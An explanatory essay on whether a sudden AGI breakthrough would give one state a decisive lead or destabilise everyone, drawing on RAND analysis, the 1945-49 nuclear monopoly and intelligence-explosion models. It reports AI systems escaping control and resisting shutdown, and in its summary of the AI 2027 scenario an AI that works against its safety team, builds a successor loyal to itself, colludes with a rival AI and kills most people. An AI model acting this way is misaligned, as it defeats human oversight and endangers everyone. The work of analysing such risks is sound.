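# A sudden AGI breakthrough: a windfall for one power, or instability for all

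## What the two outcomes are and what separates them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work. Companies in the United States and China are trying to build it, and strategists disagree about how its sudden arrival would affect the balance of power between states. Some expect the first country to get AGI to gain an economic and military lead that nobody else could match. Others expect the race for it, or the fear of losing, to lead to war, sabotage and careless engineering, and to put terrible weapons in the hands of people who could never have built them before.

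Both outcomes could follow from the same event. Jim Mitre directs work on global and emerging risks at RAND, a nonprofit research organisation that has long advised the American military. In March 2025, in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, he asked a US Senate subcommittee on cybersecurity to suppose that a leading AI lab announces a new model. At the touch of a button, it can do the work of a million programmers, each as good as the top 1 percent of humans. Mitre asked what the US government would do and left the question open, but warned that such a model could upset the balance between attack and defence in cyberspace. If the lab is American and keeps the model to itself, Washington gains the equivalent of a million elite programmers that Beijing lacks. The same announcement might also persuade Beijing that it must act soon, or tempt a thief to copy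 the model.

### The terms

In this debate, a breakthrough is a jump in AI ability so fast that rivals and institutions cannot adjust before someone uses it. An AI that took twenty years to match Mitre's million programmers would not qualify, because armies and competitors would have adapted along the way.

A windfall is a large economic or military gain that goes mainly to the actor that gets AGI first. If every major economy has the technology within a few months and all of them grow richer, the gain is large but nobody has a windfall. The extreme form is what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to allow complete world domination. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) uses the phrase slightly more loosely, for overwhelming military and economic dominance over everyone else. People who expect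 such an advantage mostly expect it to come from superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people in nearly every cognitive field. They think AGI matters because it could do AI research itself and so reach superintelligence quickly, a process known as an intelligence explosion.

Instability is harder to define. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) notes that scholars of international relations generally use the word to mean conflict between states. That sense leaves out several of the dangers people associate with AGI, some of which involve no government. Instability is better defined here as a marked rise in the chance of war, sabotage, unsafe racing, mass-casualty attack by small groups, or loss of control over AI. Loss of control means that AI systems act against the intentions of the people who run them,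 and nobody can correct the systems.

### Has AGI arrived?

Some prominent people think AGI is already here. When OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, the company's president, Greg Brockman, closed a press briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era." He had also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept", which led the technology columnist M.G. Siegler to conclude in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026) that the term had become marketing. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said AGI had arrived. Neither Brockman nor Huang gave a definition or a test, and no generally accepted test exists, as the AGI Society pointed out in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026).

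Researchers are just as divided. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, whom Musser interviewed for *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, dates AGI to the first large language models. Those models could barely make a coherent argument, but people could ask them to do almost anything, which is what he takes "general" to mean. Joscha Bach, an early figure in the field, holds that a truly intelligent system would not need the entire internet to learn.

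Much of this quarrel comes down to what each person wants the machine to do. Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025), in *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI*, a report from RAND Europe and the think tank Centre for Future Generations, sort the definitions in circulation into four milestones:

- AI matches or exceeds people at AI research and development.
- AI does the same across the rest of science, apart from the hands-on part. It reads the literature, forms hypotheses, plans experiments and tells people how to run them. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has this in mind when he writes of a "country of geniuses in a datacentre".
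- AI can do all cognitive work, including office jobs that depend on knowledge nobody has written down.
- AI can do all work, physical work included. OpenAI's definition, which speaks of "most economically valuable work", arguably reaches this far. Google DeepMind's leaves physical tasks out.

Negele and colleagues suggest that AI might pass the milestones in roughly this order, because it improves fastest where data is plentiful and success is easy to measure. AI could therefore do prize-winning science before it can do routine office work. They also expect experts to keep disagreeing about AGI until AI is broadly superhuman, since each new achievement will meet some definitions but not others.

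The record up to December 2026 fits that expectation rather well. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof runs to 17 million lines of computer-checkable code, and independent mathematicians confirmed every step with several checking programs (Williams, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, 2026). Six weeks earlier OpenAI had announced 722 manuscripts, each solving a well-known open problem (Häggström, *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, 2026). AI has progressed more slowly at office work. The research group Epoch AI gave leading models some of its own regular tasks, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded them by the standard it applies to people. The best models scored 65 percent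 on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, *We tried to automate Epoch*, 2026). In another round in November, none of six models, including the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities, met the standard it expects of an employee (Hong, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). The business professor Ethan Mollick called Anthropic's newest public model "almost" AGI, counting only intellectual tasks that a person can do on a computer (*Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, 2026).

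Which milestone AI has reached matters more to a defence ministry than whether anyone calls it AGI. A country whose AI excels at AI research may pull further ahead in AI while its shipyards build no faster than before. Rapid growth across a whole economy needs AI closer to the third milestone, and a surge in factory output or weapons production needs much of the fourth. So a person can believe that AGI has arrived and still think a windfall is far off.

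Mitre and Predd's *On the Geopolitics of AGI* describes the threshold as "unknown, potentially unknowable". If a company cannot be sure whether its own model has crossed it, a foreign intelligence service will find it even harder to tell, and may assume that the model has.

### Five national security problems

Mitre's testimony drew on a RAND paper he had written a month earlier with his colleague Joel Predd. Their list of five problems has become a common starting point for the subject. Two of the five describe ways to win, and the other three ways for things to go wrong.

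A wonder weapon is the clearest case of a windfall. Mitre's example is an AI that finds and exploits flaws in an enemy's computer defences so well that it allows a "splendid first cyber strike", which leaves the victim unable to strike back in cyberspace. Whoever had the weapon first would gain the advantage, but Mitre also expects such a capability to speed up the race and create risks that it will spread. Negele and colleagues stress how rare such weapons have been, which gives some reason to doubt that AI will produce one. They count the tank, stealth technology and the machine that broke the Enigma code among the arguable examples.

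A systemic shift would be slower and broader. As armed forces adopt AGI at scale, it could change what gives them an advantage: whether they can hide from sensors, whether a few precise weapons beat many cheap ones, and whether commanders do better to centralise decisions or delegate them. This also suggests a windfall, though perhaps not for the country that invented AGI. Mitre cites the political scientist Michael Horowitz's research on military innovation for the view that adopting a technology well has mattered more than inventing it. An inventor could therefore lose ground to an imitator that adopts AGI better.

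For non-experts, however, AGI might act as a "malicious mentor" and walk them through making a dangerous weapon, such as a destructive computer virus. Mitre concedes that knowing how to build a weapon of mass destruction is a long way from building one, but he adds that AI agents may take over some of the practical tasks. This danger threatens every state without benefiting any. The political scientist James Fearon, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, expects it to affect physical security more than any wonder weapon. If AGI let individuals everywhere design and release deadly pathogens, he writes, more than one of the world's eight billion people would try. He takes some comfort in states' shared interest in preventing this, much as Washington and Moscow came to share an interest in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons.

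Mitre's "artificial entities" are AI systems that act on their own account. An AGI with strong programming skills might "break out of the box", operate across the internet beyond human control, and resist attempts to switch it off. That would be the gravest kind of instability, and it would also cancel the windfall, because no one would hold the advantage any longer. According to Amadori and colleagues, people who expect one actor to dominate the world and people who expect human extinction largely agree on how fast AI will advance and how powerful it will become, but disagree about whether its operators can keep it under control. A third camp expects AI to take over much of the work that people do now without letting any state prevail over the rest or ending civilisation. If that camp is right, neither of the two outcomes will occur in its strong form.

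The last item on Mitre's list is instability, by which he means the race for AGI. Countries and companies competing for dominance could start the conflict that each hoped its strength would deter. He argues that governments' beliefs about AGI could matter as much as the technology.

In a later talk, which NSI summarised in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), Mitre warned that progress on one of the five problems can make another worse. A government that hurries to be first to a wonder weapon has less time to test whether it can control what it is building. If it instead shares the technology widely to prevent a monopoly, it makes it easier for a malicious amateur to do harm.

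### How the prospect of a windfall can cause instability

A state about to reach AGI may promise its rivals that it will behave well afterwards, but nothing obliges it to keep that promise once it is far stronger. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. Negele and colleagues write that states left behind would have no credible guarantee that the new power would respect their core interests, and that some would see this as a threat to their existence. A state in that position can race harder and relax its own safeguards, or try to slow the rival down with export controls on chips or cyberattacks on data centres. At the extreme, it can launch a preventive attack, going to war while it still has a chance of winning because it expects to be weaker later. Few states in history have gone to war for that reason. The leader has its own motive for a preventive attack, since it may want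 to keep others from catching up.

A windfall depends on AGI working, but instability can come from a mistaken belief that it is about to work. Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist who wrote a chapter for Kreps and colleagues, argues that decision-makers' beliefs about AGI matter more for stability than how close it is or what it will do. Fearon says in his chapter that AGI is unlikely to give anyone high confidence in disarming a country that has arranged its nuclear forces well. A leader who thinks otherwise might still attack for fear of being disarmed.

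Mueller adds, however, that fear leads to war only if deterrence also fails. He points out that deterrence usually holds, because leaders tend to avoid large risks that they can see. China's leaders might not want to attack American AI projects anyway. They might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first, then copy it and put it to better use.

Analysts also disagree about which part of the race is most dangerous. In the same volume, the political scientist Sarah Kreps blames the long, uncertain period before AGI, when states must guess at what their rivals have, and suggests that a faster, more transparent race could be safer. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, blames speed, because hurried competitors cut corners on safety and security. Kreps's argument depends on openness, which the events of 2026 give little reason to expect. The Riemann proof came from a model that Anthropic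 had not released, as Häggström notes, so most outsiders learned what the model could do only after it had produced the proof.

The windfall can also come before the instability. A country might benefit from its lead for a year or two, then see the technology spread to rivals and terrorists, or find that it no longer controls its own systems.

### Six questions

Whether a particular breakthrough would favour one winner or endanger everyone depends on the answers to six questions.

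1. How sudden is the jump? Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), in *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI, imagine that by 2030 AI makes research on undersea sensing ten times faster. Each decade would then bring a century of progress, and the last of America's planned Columbia-class missile submarines would enter service in an ocean far easier to search than the one its designers had in mind. Navies do not plan for change at that speed.

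2. How long does the lead last? Rivals can copy a technology, steal it or arrive at it independently, and the cost of training and running the best models affects how soon they do. A lead of three months may be too short to build anything with.

3. Can the holder turn the lead into power? Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's effect on the military depends mainly on how well the military absorbs it, and compared an institution that cannot do so to a man at a feast with his jaw wired shut. Private ownership complicates matters further, because a government may not command the lab that makes the breakthrough.

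4. Can rivals see it coming? Warning gives them time to negotiate or to build defences. It also gives them time to attack. Without it they have to guess, and a frightened government may guess wrong.

5. Can rivals stop it? They might go after chip factories, data centres, power lines, the models or the researchers. An attack that is cheap and hard to trace is also hard to deter, though Mueller's chapter adds that attacks small enough to hide may do limited damage.

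6. Does the holder control it? A state whose AI obeys it has gained an instrument of power. If the AI does not obey, the state that won the race is in danger along with everyone else.

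## The American nuclear monopoly, 1945 to 1949

The United States was the only country with the atomic bomb for four years. It destroyed Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 and Nagasaki three days later, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949. This monopoly is the closest historical parallel to one state getting AGI first. Yet while it lasted, the Soviet Union tightened its hold on Eastern Europe, blockaded West Berlin and built its own bomb.

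### A small arsenal

The United States had very few bombs.

| Year | Bombs, official count | Total yield, megatons | Bombs, NRDC count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0.04 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 0.18 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0.26 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 1.25 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 4.19 | 235 |

The official figures come from the Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* (1994). The Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, lists higher figures in its *Table of US Nuclear Warheads*, perhaps partly because it counted at the end of each year, while the official counts from 1946 on seem to date from midsummer.

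In early 1947 the American stockpile probably held parts for about seven bombs, none of them assembled. Putting one together took 39 men more than two days, according to David Alan Rosenberg's *The Origins of Overkill* (1983). Hardly anyone knew this. Even Senator Brien McMahon, the main drafter of the law that put atomic energy under civilian control, did not know in 1949 whether the country had five bombs, fifty or five hundred. He complained in a speech, which the Federation of American Scientists publicised in *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010), that only the atomic energy commissioners, senior officers and a few others knew the number.

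Only a B-29 could deliver an atomic bomb, and it carried one at a time (Norris, *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013*, 2013). Rosenberg found that as late as 1948 the air force had only about 30 B-29s equipped for the job. They could not fly from the United States to Moscow and back, so they would have needed bases in Britain or elsewhere. *Building a Strategic Air Force* (Moody, 1995), an official history, dates the decision to create a strong atomic bomber force to the end of 1947 and describes how tight budgets then held it back. In January 1949 General Curtis LeMay, the new head of Strategic Air Command, sent his crews on a mock attack against Dayton, Ohio, and by his own account none of them completed the mission as planned.

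In September 1945, air planners asked for at least 123 atomic bombs and ideally 466, when the United States had material for one or two. General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, thought this was too many.

In May 1949 a committee under an air force general, Hubert Harmon, made the first systematic estimate of what an atomic attack would achieve. Harmon's *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort* (1949) considered a plan to bomb 70 Soviet cities. The committee expected up to 2.7 million deaths, another 4 million casualties and severe damage to oil refining. It did not expect the attack by itself to make the Soviet Union surrender or to loosen its leaders' grip on the population. It also did not think the bombing would do much to stop the Soviet army from advancing into Western Europe. The committee still favoured using the bomb early in a war, because nothing else could do so much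 damage so quickly.

### What the United States got from Moscow

James Byrnes, Truman's secretary of state, hoped the bomb would make Soviet diplomats easier to deal with. At a conference in London in September 1945, his Soviet counterpart, Vyacheslav Molotov, joked about whether Byrnes had an atomic bomb in his pocket, and then refused to give way over the Soviet-backed governments of Romania and Bulgaria. David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), the standard history of the Soviet project, concludes that the American monopoly made Stalin more careful about using force, for fear of starting a war, and less willing to compromise, for fear of looking weak.

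Communists took power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948, and in June Soviet forces cut the land routes to West Berlin. Truman sent B-29s to Britain as a warning, but none of those aircraft could carry an atomic bomb. Western pilots flew food and coal into the city for almost a year, until Stalin lifted the blockade on 12 May 1949.

Soviet forces never shot down the transport planes, and fear of the bomb may be one reason. But Stalin may not have wanted a war with the United States whatever weapons it had. Moody notes that American intelligence analysts often doubted that he wanted one. Winston Churchill said in 1949 that only the bomb had saved Europe from communism. That claim is hard to test because Stalin may never have intended to invade.

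### The plans for international control

The United States also offered to give up its monopoly. In March 1946 Dean Acheson of the State Department and David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power company, published a plan that owed much to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. An international Atomic Development Authority would control the world's uranium and run every plant that could make material for bombs. Countries could have their own power reactors, using fuel the Authority had "denatured" to make it hard to turn into a weapon. The Authority would also spread its plants around the world, so that if a government seized the ones on its territory, other countries would know at once and would have plants on their own soil to fall back on.

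Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the American proposal to the United Nations on 14 June 1946, added penalties for cheating and insisted that no country could veto them. Once adequate controls were working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that governments first ban and destroy the bombs, then work out the controls. Soviet officials called Baruch's plan a trick to preserve the monopoly. The UN's atomic energy commission approved it that December, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it never took effect.

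Whichever side moved first would have taken a serious risk. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its mines and factories to foreigners while the Americans still had bombs. Under Gromyko's, the Americans would have destroyed their bombs with no way to check whether the Soviet Union was making its own. A better plan might have reduced these risks, but Stalin had little interest in reducing them. He had ordered an all-out bomb programme on 20 August 1945, and Holloway thinks he would have wanted his own bomb even if Roosevelt had told him about the American one during the war.

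### Calls for an ultimatum

Some people wanted the United States to use its advantage while it lasted. Groves wrote in early 1946 that if the United States were truly realistic, it would destroy the capacity of any country not firmly allied with it to make atomic weapons. In April 1948 Churchill told the American ambassador in London that the West should order Soviet forces out of Berlin and eastern Germany and threaten to raze Soviet cities if they refused.

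The philosopher Bertrand Russell had gone to prison in 1918 for his writing against the First World War, but in 1946 he argued that the West should press Russia to join a world government, even at the risk of war. He predicted that Russia would give in. In a private letter of May 1948 he went further and wrote that a war, though terrible, would be worth fighting if it wiped out communism and led to world government. That November he told an audience at Westminster School that the West could fight Russia before it had the bomb, fight it afterwards with far greater losses, or submit. Newspapers reported that he wanted to attack, which he denied. In 1959 he admitted on BBC television that he had thought war might be necessary if Moscow kept refusing Baruch's proposals. He mostly advocated threatening Russia with war, but he was prepared to see the West carry out the threat.

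The mathematician John von Neumann was blunter, though his most famous remark is second-hand. Clay Blair's 1957 obituary in *Life* magazine quotes him as saying in 1950, "If you say why not bomb them tomorrow, I say why not today?" By then the Soviet Union had tested its bomb and the monopoly was over, but Blair added that von Neumann had also favoured attacking before Moscow could get the bomb.

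Washington had practical reasons to reject preventive war. It had too few bombs, and it had sent most of its army home, so it could not have kept Soviet troops out of Western Europe. It did not know where the Soviet atomic plants were. It also thought it had time, since the CIA considered mid-1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb. Truman had moral objections too. In July 1948 he told officials that the bomb was not a military weapon, because it killed women and children. In April 1950 *NSC 68*, a secret review of American strategy, rejected preventive war partly on the grounds that most Americans would find it unacceptable and that bombing alone probably would not make Moscow surrender.

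### How the Soviet Union caught up

Stalin's scientists had help from at least three spies at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist, gave them the most information. In February 1945 he passed on the principle of implosion, in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium until it detonates, and explained why a simpler design would fail with plutonium. In June he handed over a sketch of the bomb with its dimensions. Theodore Hall, another physicist, independently supplied similar information, so Soviet scientists could check one account against the other. Hall approached the Soviets because he thought an American monopoly would be dangerous. David Greenglass, a machinist, provided a rough sketch of one component.

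Soviet spies found it easy to learn the bomb's design partly because the scientists at Los Alamos were in a hurry. To speed up the work, the scientists met every week to discuss all aspects of the design, so even junior staff could form a fairly complete picture.

Estimates of how much time espionage saved the Soviet Union vary. American accounts have often put it at three to five years. Holloway estimates one or two, because he thinks a shortage of uranium delayed the project more than a lack of knowledge did. Even with stolen designs, the Soviet Union had to find and mine the ore, build a reactor and extract the plutonium. Uranium that Soviet troops seized in Germany also saved time. The first Soviet bomb closely copied the American one, but Soviet physicists were already working on a lighter, more powerful design of their own, which they tested in 1951.

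American officials learned of the Soviet test only when an air force plane picked up radioactive dust east of the Kamchatka peninsula on 3 September 1949, five days after the explosion.

### Two readings of the monopoly

Norris writes that the United States could never take advantage of its technical leads, then or later, and that the Soviet Union eventually matched every one. He quotes Chester Barnard, a telephone executive who helped write the Acheson-Lilienthal plan and in 1950 called the pursuit of security through nuclear superiority "a most deadly illusion". Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann studied many more cases in *Nuclear Weapons and Coercive Diplomacy* (2017) and found that nuclear states are no better than other states at forcing their rivals to make concessions.

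In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom suggests that the United States could have used its nuclear monopoly to achieve domination by building up its arsenal, threatening to destroy the industry behind any rival's bomb programme, and carrying out the threat if necessary. He thinks a gentler option was to use the monopoly to negotiate a strong world government, and he treats the Baruch plan as an attempt at that.

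The stockpile figures support Norris for the early years. In 1947 the United States could not have carried out Bostrom's threat, because it had only 13 unassembled bombs and did not know where to aim them. It might have had many more if Truman had kept up the wartime effort, so its restraint in the 1940s was largely a choice not to build more weapons. According to the Department of Energy, American factories built 43 bombs in 1948 and, after Washington decided to spend the money, 644 in 1952. By 1953 the stockpile had reached 1,169, while the Soviet Union probably had little more than a hundred. The United States was therefore better placed to win a nuclear war a few years after losing its monopoly than at any time during it.

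A state with an early AGI would similarly risk losing its lead while its government is still deciding what to do with it.

### How far AI resembles the bomb

In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (June 2026), the historian Niall Ferguson compared the present to the period between August 1945 and August 1949, though he called the analogy imperfect. He wrote after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that finds serious flaws in widely used software. Ferguson worries about how an American lead looks to Beijing. He argues that Truman's government showed striking self-restraint, and that Xi Jinping has less reason to expect restraint from the current American government. He is more hopeful about negotiations. The Soviet Union would not discuss arms limits until it had caught up, but he thinks China ought to want talks now, because it is behind and therefore vulnerable.

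Some differences between AI and the bomb would make an AI lead more useful. A bomb can only destroy or threaten, so Truman could not have gained much from it without risking a war he thought monstrous. A government with AGI could use it to design drugs, run factories or read a rival's messages, and grow much stronger without attacking anyone. Bostrom lists several things that might stop people from exploiting a decisive advantage, including uncertainty, the difficulty of acting together and the burdens of a takeover. He doubts that they would hold back a superintelligence acting for itself. A sufficiently capable AI could also help its owners with all of them.

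Other differences would make the lead shorter. Companies developed today's leading models and sell access to them, whereas the American government owned the bomb and kept it secret. A spy who copied a finished model would also have the working system, not just a sketch like Fuchs's. He would still need chips to run it, which are AI's closest equivalent to uranium.

AI is also harder to regulate by treaty than nuclear technology. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, point out that nuclear technology has specialized uses and needs plants that outsiders can observe. Civilian and military AI are often the same system, so inspectors would have to examine a country's commercial and military secrets. Vaynman and Volpe would settle for rules that make military AI distinguishable from civilian AI, with leading states and companies enforcing them together.

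Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), add that nobody can count AI the way they count planes or missiles, so two governments could each believe they were ahead. They discuss proposals to give an international body a monopoly on advanced AI research, modeled on the Acheson-Lilienthal and Baruch plans, and expect some of the obstacles of 1946 to return. They see another obstacle in the long run, because better algorithms may let people build superintelligence on ordinary hardware. They also warn that the winner of the race could lose control of what it had built, a danger with no counterpart in 1945.

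The comparison is weakest on how a lead changes over time. The first atomic bombs did not help Los Alamos design the next ones, and the American lead shrank as Soviet engineers worked through problems the Americans had already solved. An AI that could do AI research would in effect add researchers to the team that built it, so its owner might pull further ahead while a rival was trying to catch up.

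## A lead that grows through an intelligence explosion

The idea of an intelligence explosion goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good, who pointed out in 1965 that designing machines is itself intellectual work. He was not thinking about rivalry between states.

In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom compares the length of the "takeoff", AI's climb from roughly human ability to superintelligence, with the leader's head start over the runner-up. He thought the runner-up in past technology races had typically been a few months to a few years behind. If a takeoff lasts only days or weeks, the leader will probably finish before anyone else starts, and may gain a decisive strategic advantage. If it lasts decades, several projects will probably go through it at the same time. Bostrom thought a takeoff of months or years could produce either outcome.

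Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, applied this reasoning to the United States and China in his essay *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected companies to use huge numbers of automated researchers to improve AI, making a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less. Amadori and colleagues quote his conclusion that a lead of "mere months" could be decisive, because it could separate roughly human-level systems from substantially superhuman ones. They also quote an investor pitch in which Anthropic predicted that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up.

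### The *AI 2027* scenario

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) tells the story month by month, using two fictional rivals, the American company OpenBrain and the Chinese company DeepCent. Daniel Kokotajlo used to work at OpenAI, and Eli Lifland is a leading forecaster.

In AI 2027, OpenBrain concentrates on AIs that are good at AI research, because automating more of its own research lets it move faster. AI 2027 measures this effect with a multiplier. At a multiplier of 3, the company makes as much progress on algorithms in one week as it would have made in three weeks without AI. AI 2027 attributes about half of AI progress to better algorithms and the other half to more computing power, or compute, which keeps growing at its normal rate in the story.

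| Date in the story | OpenBrain's best AI | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1, a fast but scatterbrained coder | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2, almost as good as the best research engineers | 3 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3, better than any human coder | 4 |
| June 2027 | Agent-3, now doing most of the research | 10 |
| August 2027 | Agent-3, improved further | 25 |
| September 2027 | Agent-4, better than any human at AI research | 50 |

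The AI workforce grows much faster than the multiplier on algorithmic progress. In March 2027 OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which AI 2027 equates to 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times human speed. Algorithms still improve only four times as fast as they would without AI. Agent-3 can write any program the company wants, but it lacks "research taste", the ability to choose which experiments to run and interpret their results. The AIs' research taste improves over the summer. By September OpenBrain has 300,000 copies of Agent-4 that think at about 50 times human speed, and a shortage of compute for experiments has become their main constraint.

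DeepCent starts about six months behind, and China holds about 12 percent of the world's AI compute. In February 2027 Chinese spies steal Agent-2's weights, the billions of numbers that make up a trained model. They use an insider's credentials to get into about 25 servers, copy roughly 4 percent of the weights from each, and finish in under two hours. The American president orders cyberattacks in return, but they do little damage because China has moved much of its compute to a site with no outside connections.

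By August DeepCent is only two months behind OpenBrain, but that gap represents more research than the original six-month gap did. At a multiplier of 1.5, six months of OpenBrain's work equaled nine months of ordinary research on algorithms. Now that the multiplier is 25, two months equal more than four years. DeepCent's own multiplier is only 10, mainly because it has half as much compute. The stolen model let DeepCent catch up once, but it has to train the next one on its own chips.

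In September, OpenBrain's safety researchers find signs that Agent-4 is working against them. A committee of executives and officials has to decide whether to keep using it, and the scenario has a different ending for each choice.

In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the committee votes 6–4 to carry on. Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's interests instead of OpenBrain's. DeepCent slips to three months behind, and China offers large concessions in exchange for a pause. The Americans refuse because they are winning. Both governments then let their AIs run an arms build-up. In 2029 the AIs negotiate a peace that secretly serves their own interests, and in 2030 their joint successor kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

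In the slowdown ending, the vote goes 6–4 the other way. OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and replaces it with Safer-1. People can read Safer-1's reasoning, but its multiplier is only 20, against 70 for Agent-4. DeepCent starts to close the gap, so in November the president shuts down the AGI projects of five trailing American companies and has most of their compute sold to OpenBrain. This raises OpenBrain's share of the world total from 20 to 50 percent. DeepCent still catches up by December, but with five times China's compute, OpenBrain slowly pulls ahead again and eventually builds a superintelligence that obeys it. The United States wins, but a small committee controls the AI. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander, the blogger who rewrote the scenario for general readers, thought "technofeudalism" was a fair word for that kind of outcome.

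The speed of the last stages comes from a separate forecast, *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025). Kokotajlo and Lifland first estimated that, without AI's help or additional compute, people would need 19 years to go from an AI that matches the best human researchers to one vastly better than them, and another 95 to reach superintelligence. They then guessed how much the AIs available along the way would speed up the work. With multipliers rising from 25 to 250 and then 2,000, the 19 years shrink to about four months and the 95 years to about five months. These estimates are very uncertain. The 80 percent range for the 95-year step ran from 2.4 years to a million.

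### When research speeds itself up

Better AI adds research labour, but each improvement tends to need more labour than the last because researchers find the easy ideas first. An intelligence explosion happens only if the added labour outweighs the added difficulty.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sets out the equation behind several recent models, which economists first devised for technology in general. Let A stand for the efficiency of AI software, or how much useful work it gets from a given amount of compute, and L for research labour. The rate of improvement is

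dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

Here δ measures how productive each researcher is. The exponent λ is at most 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β is greater than zero, because ideas get harder to find. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, C, then labour equals C times A, and the equation becomes

dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

Growth is exponential when the exponent on A equals 1 and faster than exponential when it is greater than 1, which requires λ to be larger than β. Each doubling of cumulative research effort, meaning all the work done so far, yields λ/β doublings of software efficiency, so progress accelerates if λ/β is greater than 1.

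Suppose that λ is 1 and that the first doubling of efficiency after AI takes over takes 12 months.

- If each doubling of effort yields exactly one doubling of efficiency, the second doubling needs twice as much new work as the first. The AI workforce has also become twice as productive, so it takes 12 months again.
- If each doubling of effort yields two doublings, the second needs only about 1.4 times as much new work. It takes eight and a half months, and the third takes six.
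- If each doubling of effort yields only half a doubling, the second needs four times as much new work. It takes 24 months, the third takes 48, and the explosion fizzles.

In the middle case, the doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings would fit into about 41 months. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects this to literally happen. Something will stop the process first, and his paper is largely about one possible obstacle.

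The equation treats improvement as continuous, but a company must design, train and deploy a model before that model can help with the next one. Ord calls the time this loop takes the "generation time". If it has a minimum, the number of generations per year is limited, so growth cannot reach infinity in a finite time however much each generation adds, though it can still be faster than exponential. Ord doubts that generation times can approach zero. Replacing today's most advanced chipmaking machines takes decades, and improving the main training run takes months. An AI can rewrite the software tools around itself in seconds, but he expects the gains from that alone to run out soon.

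He thinks an explosion might well have several phases. Progress would accelerate as machines took over from people, continue for a while at a fast but steady exponential rate, and then level off.

A long generation time also limits how quickly a leader can pull ahead. If each new generation takes three months, a rival six months behind is two generations back, which is a serious gap but much smaller than the one between a chimpanzee and Einstein.

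### What a six-month lead is worth

Ord warns that faster research would widen the gap in ability between a leader and a rival a few months behind. Suppose, for example, that a rival is six months behind when the leader's progress becomes ten times faster. The rival gets the same speed-up when it reaches the same point, and the leader stops progressing after six months because it runs out of improvements to make. The table measures everything in months of ordinary progress, counting from where the leader stood when it sped up.

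| Months since the speed-up | Leader | Rival | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −6 | 6 |
| 3 | 30 | −3 | 33 |
| 6 | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| 9 | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| 12 | 60 | 60 | 0 |

After six months the leader is ahead by the equivalent of five years of ordinary progress, but six months later it has no lead. If it wants to use that lead to disarm its rival, dictate a treaty or make its own AI safer, it has a few months to do so, and it may not know when the lead will end.

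The rival was never more than six months behind by the calendar. An intelligence explosion makes each month of lead more valuable but doesn't necessarily make the lead longer. The rival falls further behind in time only if something slows it down, such as a shortage of chips or sabotage. In the race ending, DeepCent slips from two months behind to three while it has half of OpenBrain's compute and new American export controls make chips harder to get.

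The table also assumes that both sides reach the same ceiling. Ord points out that an explosion could stall well below the limits of intelligence because it lacked the right training data or started from a poor design. If the leader's design had a higher ceiling than the rival's, the leader could keep part of its lead permanently.

Theft would close the gap sooner. A rival that copied the leader's newest model in month six, and had the chips to run it, would make up 60 months of progress in an afternoon. For this reason, some of the analysts Rendall and colleagues cite think espionage would make any advantage short-lived.

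### Is it happening yet?

Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude had led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. The company used its own models to rate the work. The rise is more striking than the level, because if Claude had done its 26 percent instantly and the remaining work had taken as long as before, the same research would have gone only about 1.35 times as fast.

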